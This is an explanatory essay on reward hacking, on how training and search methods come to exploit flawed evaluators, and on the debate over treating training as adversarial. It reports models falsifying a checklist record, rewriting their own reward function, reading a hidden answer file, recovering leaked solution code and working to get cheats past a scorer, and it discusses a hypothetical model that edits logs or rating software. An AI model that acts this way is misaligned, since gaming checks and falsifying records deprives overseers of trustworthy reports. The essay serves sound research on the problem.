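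Training on the outputs that best-of-n selects can reinforce an exploit only after the exploit has appeared by chance. If about one sample in 1,000 contains it, a first round of 100 prompts with ten samples each has a 37% chance of containing no copies, and imitating the selected outputs may then make the exploit rarer. With 10,000 prompts, the round would contain about 100 copies. Training on those copies can also teach the model to use the exploit on prompts where it had never appeared, which selection alone cannot do.

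The effect of selection doesn't compound in this way with pass/fail tests. After one perfect round every output passes, so later rounds leave the proportion of exploits on each problem unchanged. The proportion in the whole dataset also depends on how many passing programs developers keep from each problem. In the earlier example, exploits made up 17% of passing programs on an easier problem and 72% on a harder one. If half the problems are of each kind and developers keep every passing program, exploits make up 30% of the data, because the easier problems contribute more programs. If they keep one passing program per problem to balance the data, the share rises to 45%.

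Replacing a faulty evaluator fixes best-of-n immediately, because selection doesn't change the underlying model. But a model fine-tuned on the selected outputs keeps the exploit and can produce it in a single sample without an evaluator. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned on o4-mini solutions that had passed this kind of selection, and 1.2% of those solutions were cheats.

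## What can search within a single task find that independent samples miss?

Best-of-n sampling draws complete outputs independently, so a sample that comes close to an exploit doesn't help the next one find it. Two other methods use feedback from earlier steps or attempts. In *guided search*, the evaluator scores unfinished outputs and the search continues only from those that score well. In the other method, an agent finishes an attempt, reads the result, and tries again with that result in its context. Both methods can reach outputs that the model would almost never produce in a single independent sample, without changing the model's parameters.

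### Five unlikely steps

Suppose an exploit takes five unusual steps, and the model picks the right step with probability 0.05 each time. A single sample then contains the whole exploit with probability $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million.

A guided search could draw 64 candidates for the first step, keep the one with the highest score, draw 64 continuations of it, and so on. If the evaluator always ranks the exploit's next step highest, the search succeeds whenever that step appears at least once among the 64 candidates in every round. The probability of this is

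$$(1-0.95^{64})^5\approx 0.83,$$

at a cost of 320 candidate steps. Sixty-four complete outputs contain just as many steps, and the chance that one of them is the exploit is 0.002%. Best-of-n would need about 5.6 million outputs to reach 83%.

The chance depends on how often the evaluator scores the work. If it scores only after the second step and at the end, and the search chooses from 64 candidates each time, the chance falls to 0.12%. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats best-of-n and step-by-step search as one method with different spacing between checks. Adapting the spacing raised accuracy by up to 3.1% over step-by-step search and up to 3.6% over best-of-n, with less than half the compute. The paper did not measure exploits.

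The 83% depends entirely on the intermediate scores. If the evaluator chooses at random at one of the five steps, the chance drops to 4.3%, which is still about 140,000 times that of a single sample. If it chooses at random at every step, the search uses more compute but is no more likely than a single sample to find the exploit. If it ranks one of the exploit's steps below the alternatives, the search will discard that step almost every time. Best-of-n would then do better, because it keeps the exploit in the rare case that a sample contains all of it.

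Whether search helps find the lookup table for the median problem depends on the scoring. If the score is the fraction of the five tests passed, each correct entry raises it by a fifth, so a search can build the table one entry at a time. If a program has to pass all five tests, the first four entries don't raise the score.

Practical searches usually keep several candidates per round, a method called *beam search*, so one bad ranking does less damage. Some kinds of tree search can also return to an abandoned branch, but this takes more compute.

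### When the step scores are wrong

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used a PaLM 2 model to compare beam search with best-of-n on competition mathematics. Their evaluator scored each step of a solution by predicting how likely the model was to reach the correct answer from there. They first trained an evaluator on published human labels, but even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspect this happened because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4 and looked different from PaLM 2's.

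Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often fell below best-of-n. On the easier problems, more beam search lowered accuracy, while more best-of-n sampling with the same evaluator did not. Some of the solutions that the search selected ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. These look like exploits of the step scores.

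Snell and colleagues also tried *lookahead search*, which simulates a few further steps before scoring a candidate. It generally did worst at equal budgets, and they took this as more evidence that stronger optimisation exploits the evaluator more. But looking three steps ahead takes four times as much computation per candidate, so the search can try only a quarter as many, which could also explain the result.

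Beam search kept its advantage on problems of medium difficulty. Snell and colleagues suggest that when the evaluator's judgments are already mostly right, more search amplifies any spurious features the evaluator has learned, but that on harder problems the model needs guidance to produce a correct solution at all.

Underrating correct work does more damage in guided search than in best-of-n. If the evaluator underrates one correct output among many, best-of-n can pick another, but when guided search discards an underrated first step, it also loses everything that would have followed. If the correct path survives each round with probability 0.9, it survives ten rounds only about 35% of the time.

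Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured this loss with two 7-billion-parameter models. They counted a problem as solved if at least one final solution was correct. With a single final solution, guided search beat ordinary sampling, in some settings by more than 20 percentage points. With 32, it fell behind by about 5 to 30 points, depending on the evaluator and the problems, even though it had the advantage of generating eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

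They then traced failed searches back to the round where each went wrong. In 77% to 89% of failures, the model had produced a step that could lead to the correct answer, but the evaluator had not selected it. Generating more candidates per round did not help and sometimes made results worse.

The losses were largest on hard problems. This seems to contradict Snell and colleagues, but they checked only the one answer the evaluator selected, while Yu, Li and Wang checked whether any correct solution survived. Ordinary sampling may well produce a correct solution to a hard problem among 32 attempts, but the evaluator may not select it.

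A search can also rank unfinished outputs by the model's own probabilities and use an outside evaluator only at the end. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this version, applying the coverage measure of Huang and colleagues to single tokens as well as whole outputs. If each of the five steps above were one token, coverage would be 20 per step and $20^5$, or 3.2 million, for the whole exploit. Guarantees for best-of-n depend on whole-output coverage, which can grow exponentially with length. The paper proves a guarantee for a modified beam search, and the part of it due to search failures depends mainly on per-token coverage.

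The proof by He and colleagues requires the best output to be more probable per token, on average, than its rivals at every stage. A path made of 5% steps would normally fail this condition, since more common continuations outrank it. They also construct a case where the condition does not hold and a search that keeps one path loses the best output at least three times in four, no matter how many samples it draws. So a search that follows the model's probabilities should tend to discard rare exploits, along with rare good solutions, but it does not protect against exploits that the model is likely to produce.

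### Sampling until the tests pass

A test suite usually can't score an unfinished program, so a simple alternative is to keep sampling until a program passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used its ordinary unit tests as the evaluator and a much larger set of tests as the true score.

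As with best-of-n, drawing more samples for one problem does not make a passing program more likely to be correct. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single program from GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited sampling against the ordinary tests.

Across many problems, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, even though the samples were independent. Easy problems yield a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

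The two median-type problems from earlier illustrate the effect. On the easier one, 23% of programs pass, and 17% of those that pass are wrong. On the harder one, 6.8% pass, and 72% of those are wrong. Suppose half of all problems are like the easier one and half are like the harder one, a correct program is worth 1, and a wrong one is worth −1.

| Attempts allowed | Problems with a passing program | Share of these programs that are wrong | Average value per problem |
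|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 0.06 |
| 9 | 69% | 36% | 0.19 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 45% | 0.11 |

Nine attempts is the best limit here, even if computation is free. Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits when they set the harm from a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one. The best limit was then at most five attempts for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When they assumed less harm, the best limit was much higher for some models, because their share of wrong programs rose only slowly with more attempts.

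These wrong programs count as exploits, but when Stroebl and colleagues read ten of them, the recurring faults they found were ordinary bugs. One program converted decimals to whole numbers, another failed on an empty list, and another was too slow for large inputs. Nothing about these bugs suggests that the model was targeting the tests.

### Attempts that build on earlier ones

An agent that sees why its last attempt failed can change its approach. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested whether this leads models to find exploits they don't produce in a single attempt. After each low-scoring attempt, they showed the model its reward, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again with the whole record in its context.

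In the main task, a user asks whether everything on a checklist was done before an expensive experiment began. Some items were not done, and it is too late to do them. The model could earn the reward only by falsifying the record.

GPT-4o-mini did this in none of 10,240 independent attempts, but with reflection it did so in 2% of 512 rollouts, each containing several attempts. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the difference. With no successes in 10,240 attempts, the success rate per attempt is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, so even a set of ten independent attempts would include a success less than 0.3% of the time. The more capable models went from just above zero to as much as 97%.

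The set-up made the exploit easier to infer than it often would be. Honest answers always scored badly, so every low reward was evidence that the evaluator rewarded something else. The prompt also included the location of the environment's code and a statement that the model was in reinforcement learning. Even so, reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to tamper with its own reward function, the most drastic exploit in the series.

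Feedback had a smaller effect in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, which changes the tests in programming tasks so that agents can pass only by cheating. In one set of tasks, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Part of that rise may come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback. When the agents could instead stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Some of the cheating therefore seems to depend on repeatedly prompting agents to retry a task that has no honest solution.

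### Ten games of Wordle

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, recorded when an agent first finds an exploit. They added a simulated file system to a collection of text games and planted exploits in it, so a program could detect every use. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the full record of earlier games in their context. In Wordle, the player guesses a secret five-letter word using feedback on each guess. A file somewhere in the system contained the answer, and opening it counted as an exploit.

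GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the file, though they often played several games before they found it. Once a model had opened the file, it almost always did so again in later games. The other two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never opened it.

Memory is enough to explain the behaviour that Roth and colleagues call addictive. After the first discovery, the context contains the file's location and a record of how useful it was, so finding the file again takes one command instead of several games. Trajectories with an early exploit may also be the ones where the model was more inclined to explore.

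Another experiment suggests that the other two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, were held back because they didn't look for the solution file. When the prompt stated where the file was, both models opened it in every one of 30 trajectories. When the file was in the home directory and they only had to list the directory's contents to find it, neither ever opened it. They were evidently able and willing to use the file, at least once the prompt had mentioned it, though they may have taken the mention as permission. For the other three models, the exploit rate fell as the file became harder to find.

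By contrast, most models exploited more as the games became harder. Roth and colleagues cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two and made two other puzzles harder in similar ways. Forbidding hacks reduced them but did not eliminate them. However, the Wordle rules in the ten-game experiment did not prohibit reading files, so Roth and colleagues acknowledge that some of what the detector counted may have been curiosity.

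### Stumbling on a flaw and working it out

Wordle also had a planted bug. If a guess was shorter than five letters, the program filled in the missing letters from the secret word. A player who hadn't read the code could discover this only by breaking the word-length rule, and might play for a long time without doing so. In one published reasoning trace, before making any guess, a model with two guesses per game read the source code, noticed the padding and planned to submit a single letter.

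Inference needs fewer trials because it uses prior knowledge and the results of earlier attempts. A model trained on a lot of code can start from a short list of the usual ways graders fail. Suppose the list has 20 candidates, and one of them works on this grader. Picking at random, with no memory of what has failed, takes 20 attempts on average, while picking without repeats takes 10.5. If every result rules out half the remaining candidates, five attempts are always enough. Memory helps, but most of the saving compared with millions of blind samples comes from the list.

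A plan also makes a model more likely to take all the steps in a sequence, as it did for the policy that decided at the start to drive a lap. Once the model has inferred what the grader checks, it might take each step of the five-step exploit with a probability of 95%, in which case it would complete all five 77% of the time. It can do this without any reward for the first four steps, even where flat or misleading intermediate scores would stop a guided search.

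This only works if the model's ideas about the grader are right or the feedback corrects them. If the only feedback is "fail", each attempt rules out at most one idea, and the model may not think of a flaw that resembles nothing in its training data. It is also hard to tell how often models infer exploits this way. The traces from Roth and colleagues show models weighing legitimate play against a hack, but they are selected examples. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided not to use the short-word bug because that would break the rules of the game, but it still investigated where the program stored the secret word.

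Exploits aimed at a grader also appeared outside planted tests. In a July 2026 evaluation, OpenAI agents worked together for days to get cheats past the scorer, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

When a model discovers an exploit in context, the exploit is lost when that context ends unless training preserves it. In reinforcement learning for agents, one rollout can contain many attempts, so the relevant baseline rate, $p_0$, is the rate per rollout. For GPT-4o-mini and the checklist, that rate was 2% with reflection and below 0.03% without. If the time to onset grows as $1/p_0$, as in the plain-gradient toy model, reflection would reduce the number of training steps before onset by a factor of more than 60, though each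 rollout would be longer.

In a small experiment, McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own successful attempts at a series of exploitable tasks. They collected these either from single attempts or from up to five attempts with reflection, using the same number of output tokens for each method. They then tested the models without reflection. In two of the three runs trained on reflected attempts, the model occasionally rewrote its own reward function. This never happened in the three runs trained on single attempts, but two of those stopped early because single attempts produced too few successes to train on.

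## Does this make training a search against its evaluator?

Training can lead a policy to exploit its evaluator even though nobody involved wants the evaluator to fail. Developers who consider such training adversarial will look for the worst input the evaluator accepts, as a security engineer would with a login page. Those who don't will mostly care how accurate the evaluator is on typical outputs.

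### The dispute

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks computer security is a poor analogy for training. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Pope argues that a training technique that gives a model good values 99% of the time doesn't lose its effectiveness like this, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat it. Users do try to get round a model's restrictions after release, but he attributes that adversarial pressure to the users, not the model.

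Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks that whether training becomes a search against its evaluator depends on the system's design. He imagines a system in which an actor proposes plans solely to get a high score from a grader. Such an actor will search for plans that the grader overrates, and the more plans it considers, the larger the error in the winning score tends to be. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against this kind of actor.

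But he denies that reinforcement learning has to produce such an actor. In policy-gradient training, the reward arrives after the policy has acted, and the update strengthens whatever led to the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot could get more reward by pressing the button itself, but if it never does, no update reinforces pressing it. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will converge on the highest-scoring policy, but they assume it explores far more than any real system would.

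Turner restricts this argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that another writer, gwern, considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since explained that his claim was about models that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. He accepts that training commonly finds unintended solutions, such as hard-coded test answers.

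FAR.AI defends the security view in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. It argues that a policy is especially likely to exploit an evaluator that supplies its training signal, because exploiting the evaluator is then part of the training objective. For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, it rates the incentive to exploit as high and the ability as medium. For a tool that only audits the model, it rates the incentive as medium and the ability as low. There is still some pressure to exploit an auditing tool if developers stop a run or change its settings whenever the tool raises an alarm. The adversary need not be clever; FAR.AI notes that it might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD", the standard gradient method for training neural networks.

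Ajeya Cotra worries about how exploitable errors affect a model's honesty. In the *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover, she imagines a capable future model that learns from human ratings. The ratings pass through ordinary computers, so the model might edit the log of its actions before anyone rates it, or change the rating software so that a thumbs-down counts as a thumbs-up. Cotra is unsure how often a model would try this, since people would punish it if they found out, and subtler ways of pleasing raters may be easier. But if a model tried it even once and got the reward, the update would reinforce whatever had led to the attempt.

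She concludes that such holes may select against straightforward honesty. Suppose raters prefer the honest answer on 95 of 100 questions and a comforting falsehood on the other five. A model that is always honest gets their approval 95% of the time, while a model that lies only on those five questions always gets it. How quickly training moves from the first behaviour to the second depends on how often the model samples those lies.

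Steven Byrnes objected to Turner that a conflict can exist without the system representing it. Suppose a system directly values diamonds, as it understands them, instead of a grader's opinion of its plans. If its concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the programmer may still see it exploit an edge case, while the system has found a good way to make what it considers diamonds. In Byrnes's view, this design leaves the conflict in place but outside what the system represents. After they talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. Either way, Byrnes's point holds for training. The lookup table for the median problem is an exploit because its proxy score exceeds its true score, whatever the policy represents.

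### Four properties of an attacker

People who attack computer systems want to defeat them, keep using whatever works, adapt when the owner fixes a vulnerability, and may look anywhere for the next one. A training or selection method can have some of these properties without the others.

| Property | Policy gradients | Best-of-n | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of defeating the evaluator | No | No | No |
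| Selection for its errors | Yes, if overrated outputs beat the average score, and the effect builds up over updates | Yes, if overrated outputs beat the other samples, by a factor of at most $n$ | Yes, if the intermediate scores favour the steps that lead to an error |
| Adaptation after a repair | Yes, if training continues and the policy still samples something that the repaired evaluator overrates | Only by ranking samples from the same model differently | Only by following different scores from the same model |
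| Coverage of the whole space | No, only what the changing policy samples | No, only what the original model samples | No, though it reaches much rarer outputs along paths that score well |

### A goal of defeating the evaluator

An attacker looks for outputs with a large evaluator error, $e=\hat r-r^*$. Policy gradients, best-of-n and guided search select for a large proxy score, $\hat r=r^*+e$. In the median example, a correct program and the lookup table both score 1. An attacker would submit the lookup table, but none of the three methods selects for it over the correct program.

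On a problem that the policy can't solve, this difference disappears. Every output then has $r^*=0$, so $\hat r=e$, and selecting for the proxy score is the same as selecting for the error. Pass/fail training therefore does an attacker's work on problems beyond the policy's ability, and less of it as correct solutions become common, which fits the earlier result from Lyu and colleagues on hard problems. (Graded scores give less protection, since an exploit can then outscore a correct answer.)

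People can also supply the missing goal, as researchers at FAR.AI did when they trained a Go-playing policy specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Their policy won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This shows that a strong system can lose badly to a policy trained to defeat it. It is weaker evidence about evaluators in ordinary training, where correct work also earns reward.

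### Selection for errors

A short calculation shows when training selects for errors. Take an idealised policy that can change the probability of each output separately, and train it with the natural gradient. Each output's probability then grows at a relative rate equal to its score minus the average score. The average of any quantity therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. For the evaluator error, this gives

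$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[e]=\operatorname{Cov}(e,\hat r)=\operatorname{Var}(e)+\operatorname{Cov}(e,r^*).$$

The variance is never negative, so the average error can fall only if the evaluator tends to overrate bad outputs and underrate good ones. For example, a judge that gives every answer half its true score plus a constant ranks all the answers correctly, and its average error falls as the answers improve. With pass/fail tests that never reject a correct program, the average error rises at the rate $x(1-s)$, where $x$ is the share of outputs that are exploits and $s$ is the share that pass. Selection for errors therefore stops once every output passes.

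*Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that on one set of coding tasks, the agent recovered exposed solution code, for example from build folders and package caches, in 12.33% of all trajectories and 42.84% of those with a positive reward. A trajectory that recovered exposed code was therefore about 3.5 times as likely as the average one to earn a positive reward. The team removed the leaks it had identified and protected the test files.

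Selection alone can produce the decay that Pope attributes to attackers who adapt. Suppose that tests reject 99% of the wrong programs a policy writes for a problem it can't solve. If the policy trains on whatever passes, it will write more and more programs like the 1% that pass, until the tests reject almost nothing, even though neither the tests nor the training method has changed. Even without training, best-of-n with 100 samples has a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong program that passes.

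Pope's 99%, however, is the share of uses in which a technique works, not the share of outputs that an evaluator judges correctly. Training updates select among outputs within a run, but nothing selects among runs unless developers do, for instance by keeping the run with the best scores. His argument therefore holds for a technique's reliability across runs, but it doesn't apply to the evaluator within a run.

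A judge with higher average accuracy can even be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with an accuracy of 0.933 to a version that other researchers had fine-tuned from it, which had an accuracy of 0.979. In runs on hard problems with the same starting policies, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, but this hardly affected its measured accuracy because ordinary answers rarely consist of a lone brace.

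### Adaptation to repairs

When developers repair an evaluator, a policy in training switches to another loophole, as Beigi and colleagues found when they closed two of three. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with methods that don't change the model's parameters. They added a rule to the prompt whenever a strategy exploited a simulated regulation, and they gave every method the same number of rollouts in each of 32 environments based on real regulations.

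| Method | Sees the added rules? | Updates parameters? | Known loopholes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 61% |
| Best-of-n in a single pass | No | No | 54% |
| Repeated prompting | Yes | No | 43% |

Repeated prompting is the most informative comparison because it also gave the model a growing list of rules, but without updating its parameters. It found fewer loopholes than plain sampling, so parameter updates seem to account for most of the adaptation. The reward also included a bonus for strategies that beat the best score so far, which pushed the policy to keep searching after each repair. Ordinary training has no such bonus, so it may adapt less.

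Lyu and colleagues tested whether they could predict which kind of empty answer a policy would exploit when another kind was blocked. They repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind from the start, and recorded their predictions beforehand. Exposure, which combines how often the starting policy writes a kind of answer with how often the judge accepts it, gave the correct prediction in three of the four runs, while the judge's acceptance rate alone gave it in none. The policy apparently moved to the next most exposed flaw, whereas a human attacker might begin by studying the new rule.

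A narrow repair can still appear to provoke a targeted response from the policy. Liu and colleagues report that many repairs written by language models closed only a shallow form of a loophole and left the underlying mechanism intact. A policy that has learned to use that mechanism will often sample variants of it, and the repaired evaluator will reward those that get past the new rule.

Adaptation can also fail if the repaired evaluator rejects everything the policy now writes, because all scores are then equal and group-normalised training produces no update. Training can resume only if the policy samples something else that scores, and training on the old exploit may have made all other outputs rare. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it doesn't train the underlying model, so the model's outputs stay as varied as before.

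### Coverage of the whole space

Turner's warning about graders applies most strongly to a system that compares every possible plan, because it would find the plan with the highest score no matter how improbable the plan or how wrong its score. No practical method compares every plan, but guided search can reach outputs that independent sampling would almost never produce, as in the earlier example of five unlikely steps.

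*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows why it matters which policies a method can reach. It calls a world model (a learned simulation of an environment) exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. It proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. For reward functions, some finite sets of policies are safe, but the paper finds no corresponding guarantee for world models. It also derives a planning horizon within which a system can avoid a looser form of exploitation, which is useful for guided search that plans through a learned simulation. But these results concern all the policies in a set, and don't show which of them training would reach.

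A determined attacker can find far more holes in a task's tests than models run into. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an attacker that tries to write patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference solution. It succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software engineering problems, and on 9 of 112 tasks (8%) from DeepSWE, another set. But a model that reviewed 1,344 passing results on DeepSWE's public leaderboard found only 12 (0.9%) that were wrong.

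The two DeepSWE figures aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of tasks and the other a share of passes. A model that can solve a task also doesn't need to exploit a hole in the tests. Still, anyone who judged the tests by the leaderboard alone would miss most of what the attacker found. Training against those tests could close some of the gap between the figures, because it would reinforce any wrong patch that passed.

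A method's access to the evaluator also affects what it can find. FAR.AI distinguishes attackers who know only roughly how an evaluator works, those who can query it, and those who have its code and weights. Policy gradients, best-of-n and guided search use queries. Backpropagation through a reward model uses the weights, so it can move towards an error that no sample has reached.

### Where the two analogies disagree

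A security engineer assumes that someone will eventually find any hole an attacker can reach. On the local-search view, training finds only holes near what the policy already does. On either view, the search can be mindless, like that of a fuzzer, a program that feeds altered inputs to other software. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it further. Fuzzers have no concept of an attack, but security engineers take the holes they find seriously.

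Training differs from fuzzing in two ways that support the local-search view. A fuzzer succeeds completely when one input crashes the program, whereas one rewarded exploit changes a policy only slightly. The winning exploits in Lyu and colleagues' main runs had each earned hundreds of rewards before they took hold. Fuzzers of this kind also favour inputs that trigger new behaviour, while reinforcement learning repeats what has already been rewarded and so tends to narrow the search.

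The two views make different predictions when an evaluator has a large flaw that the policy rarely hits and a smaller one that it hits often. If the size of a flaw determines which exploit dominates, an audit of the evaluator alone should be enough to predict that exploit. If training is a local search, the policy should exploit the smaller flaw first and may never exploit the larger one.

Four of Lyu and colleagues' runs set up this conflict. In two of them, the judge accepted one kind of answer 61% of the time and another 90%. In the other two, the rates were 69% and 86%. In all four runs, the starting policy wrote the less accepted kind 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the other, and the policy exploited that kind first. In three runs, the more accepted kind later took over. In the fourth, the policy stopped writing the more accepted kind before it could take over, and kept exploiting the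 less accepted kind to the end.

These results partly support both views. The local-search view correctly predicted the first exploit every time, and the fourth run shows that training can make a hole unreachable even though the starting policy could reach it. But after 300 steps, the larger hole dominated in three of the four runs, so a developer who relied on the local-search view to predict the final behaviour would usually have been wrong.

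The runs also resemble a test that Cotra proposed in the *Appendices*. She said she would change her mind if researchers could repeatedly show that a model has some ability, reward its use, and correctly predict that the model will do something else specific instead. Lyu and colleagues' policy could write the better-accepted answer, the judge rewarded that answer more often, and the team correctly predicted that the other answer would appear first. However, Cotra asked for many such results across different domains, and these results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote empty or formulaic answers. In three runs, the policy also eventually did what earned more reward, as she would expect.

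Another argument for the local view is that training can reach a behaviour only if the intermediate steps towards it are rewarded. If clumsy attempts to deceive a rater score worse than honest answers, updates will make those attempts rarer, and training may never reach skilled deception. A developer could strengthen this effect by adding careful raters who catch clumsy attempts. But a policy can get better at deception without practising it, because legitimate tasks also teach it to write persuasively and to anticipate what readers believe. The first deceptive answer it samples may therefore already be good enough to earn a reward.

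The local view would be doubtful if policies regularly learned exploits that the starting policy almost never produced, with no rewarded intermediate steps and no other training that made them more common. To show this, researchers would need enough samples from checkpoints throughout the run, since an exploit can become more likely before the policy first produces it. An exploit found by following the evaluator's gradient would not count against the local view, which is about sampled outputs.

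The security engineer's assumption would look doubtful as a forecast if policies left large holes unused in much longer runs, even when they could sample those holes and no correct answers competed for reward. The fourth run above doesn't meet these conditions. It lasted only 300 steps, the policy could solve some of the problems, and the kind of answer accepted more often had dropped out of its outputs. The mathematics run in which a policy never began to exploit its judge at the natural rate was just as short, and correct answers could earn reward there too.

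The assumption can be a sensible rule for building evaluators even if most runs miss most holes, because developers reuse test suites and reward models across many runs. If a single run has a 1% chance of finding a particular hole, the chance that at least one of 300 independent runs finds it is 95%. The case for the rule is weaker when each run has its own evaluator, or when developers can detect an exploit and discard the affected model. The case is stronger for learned evaluators. FAR.AI observes that machine learning systems remain alarmingly easy to exploit, while ordinary software has become harder to break into. An evaluator with more holes is more likely to have one close to what the policy already does.
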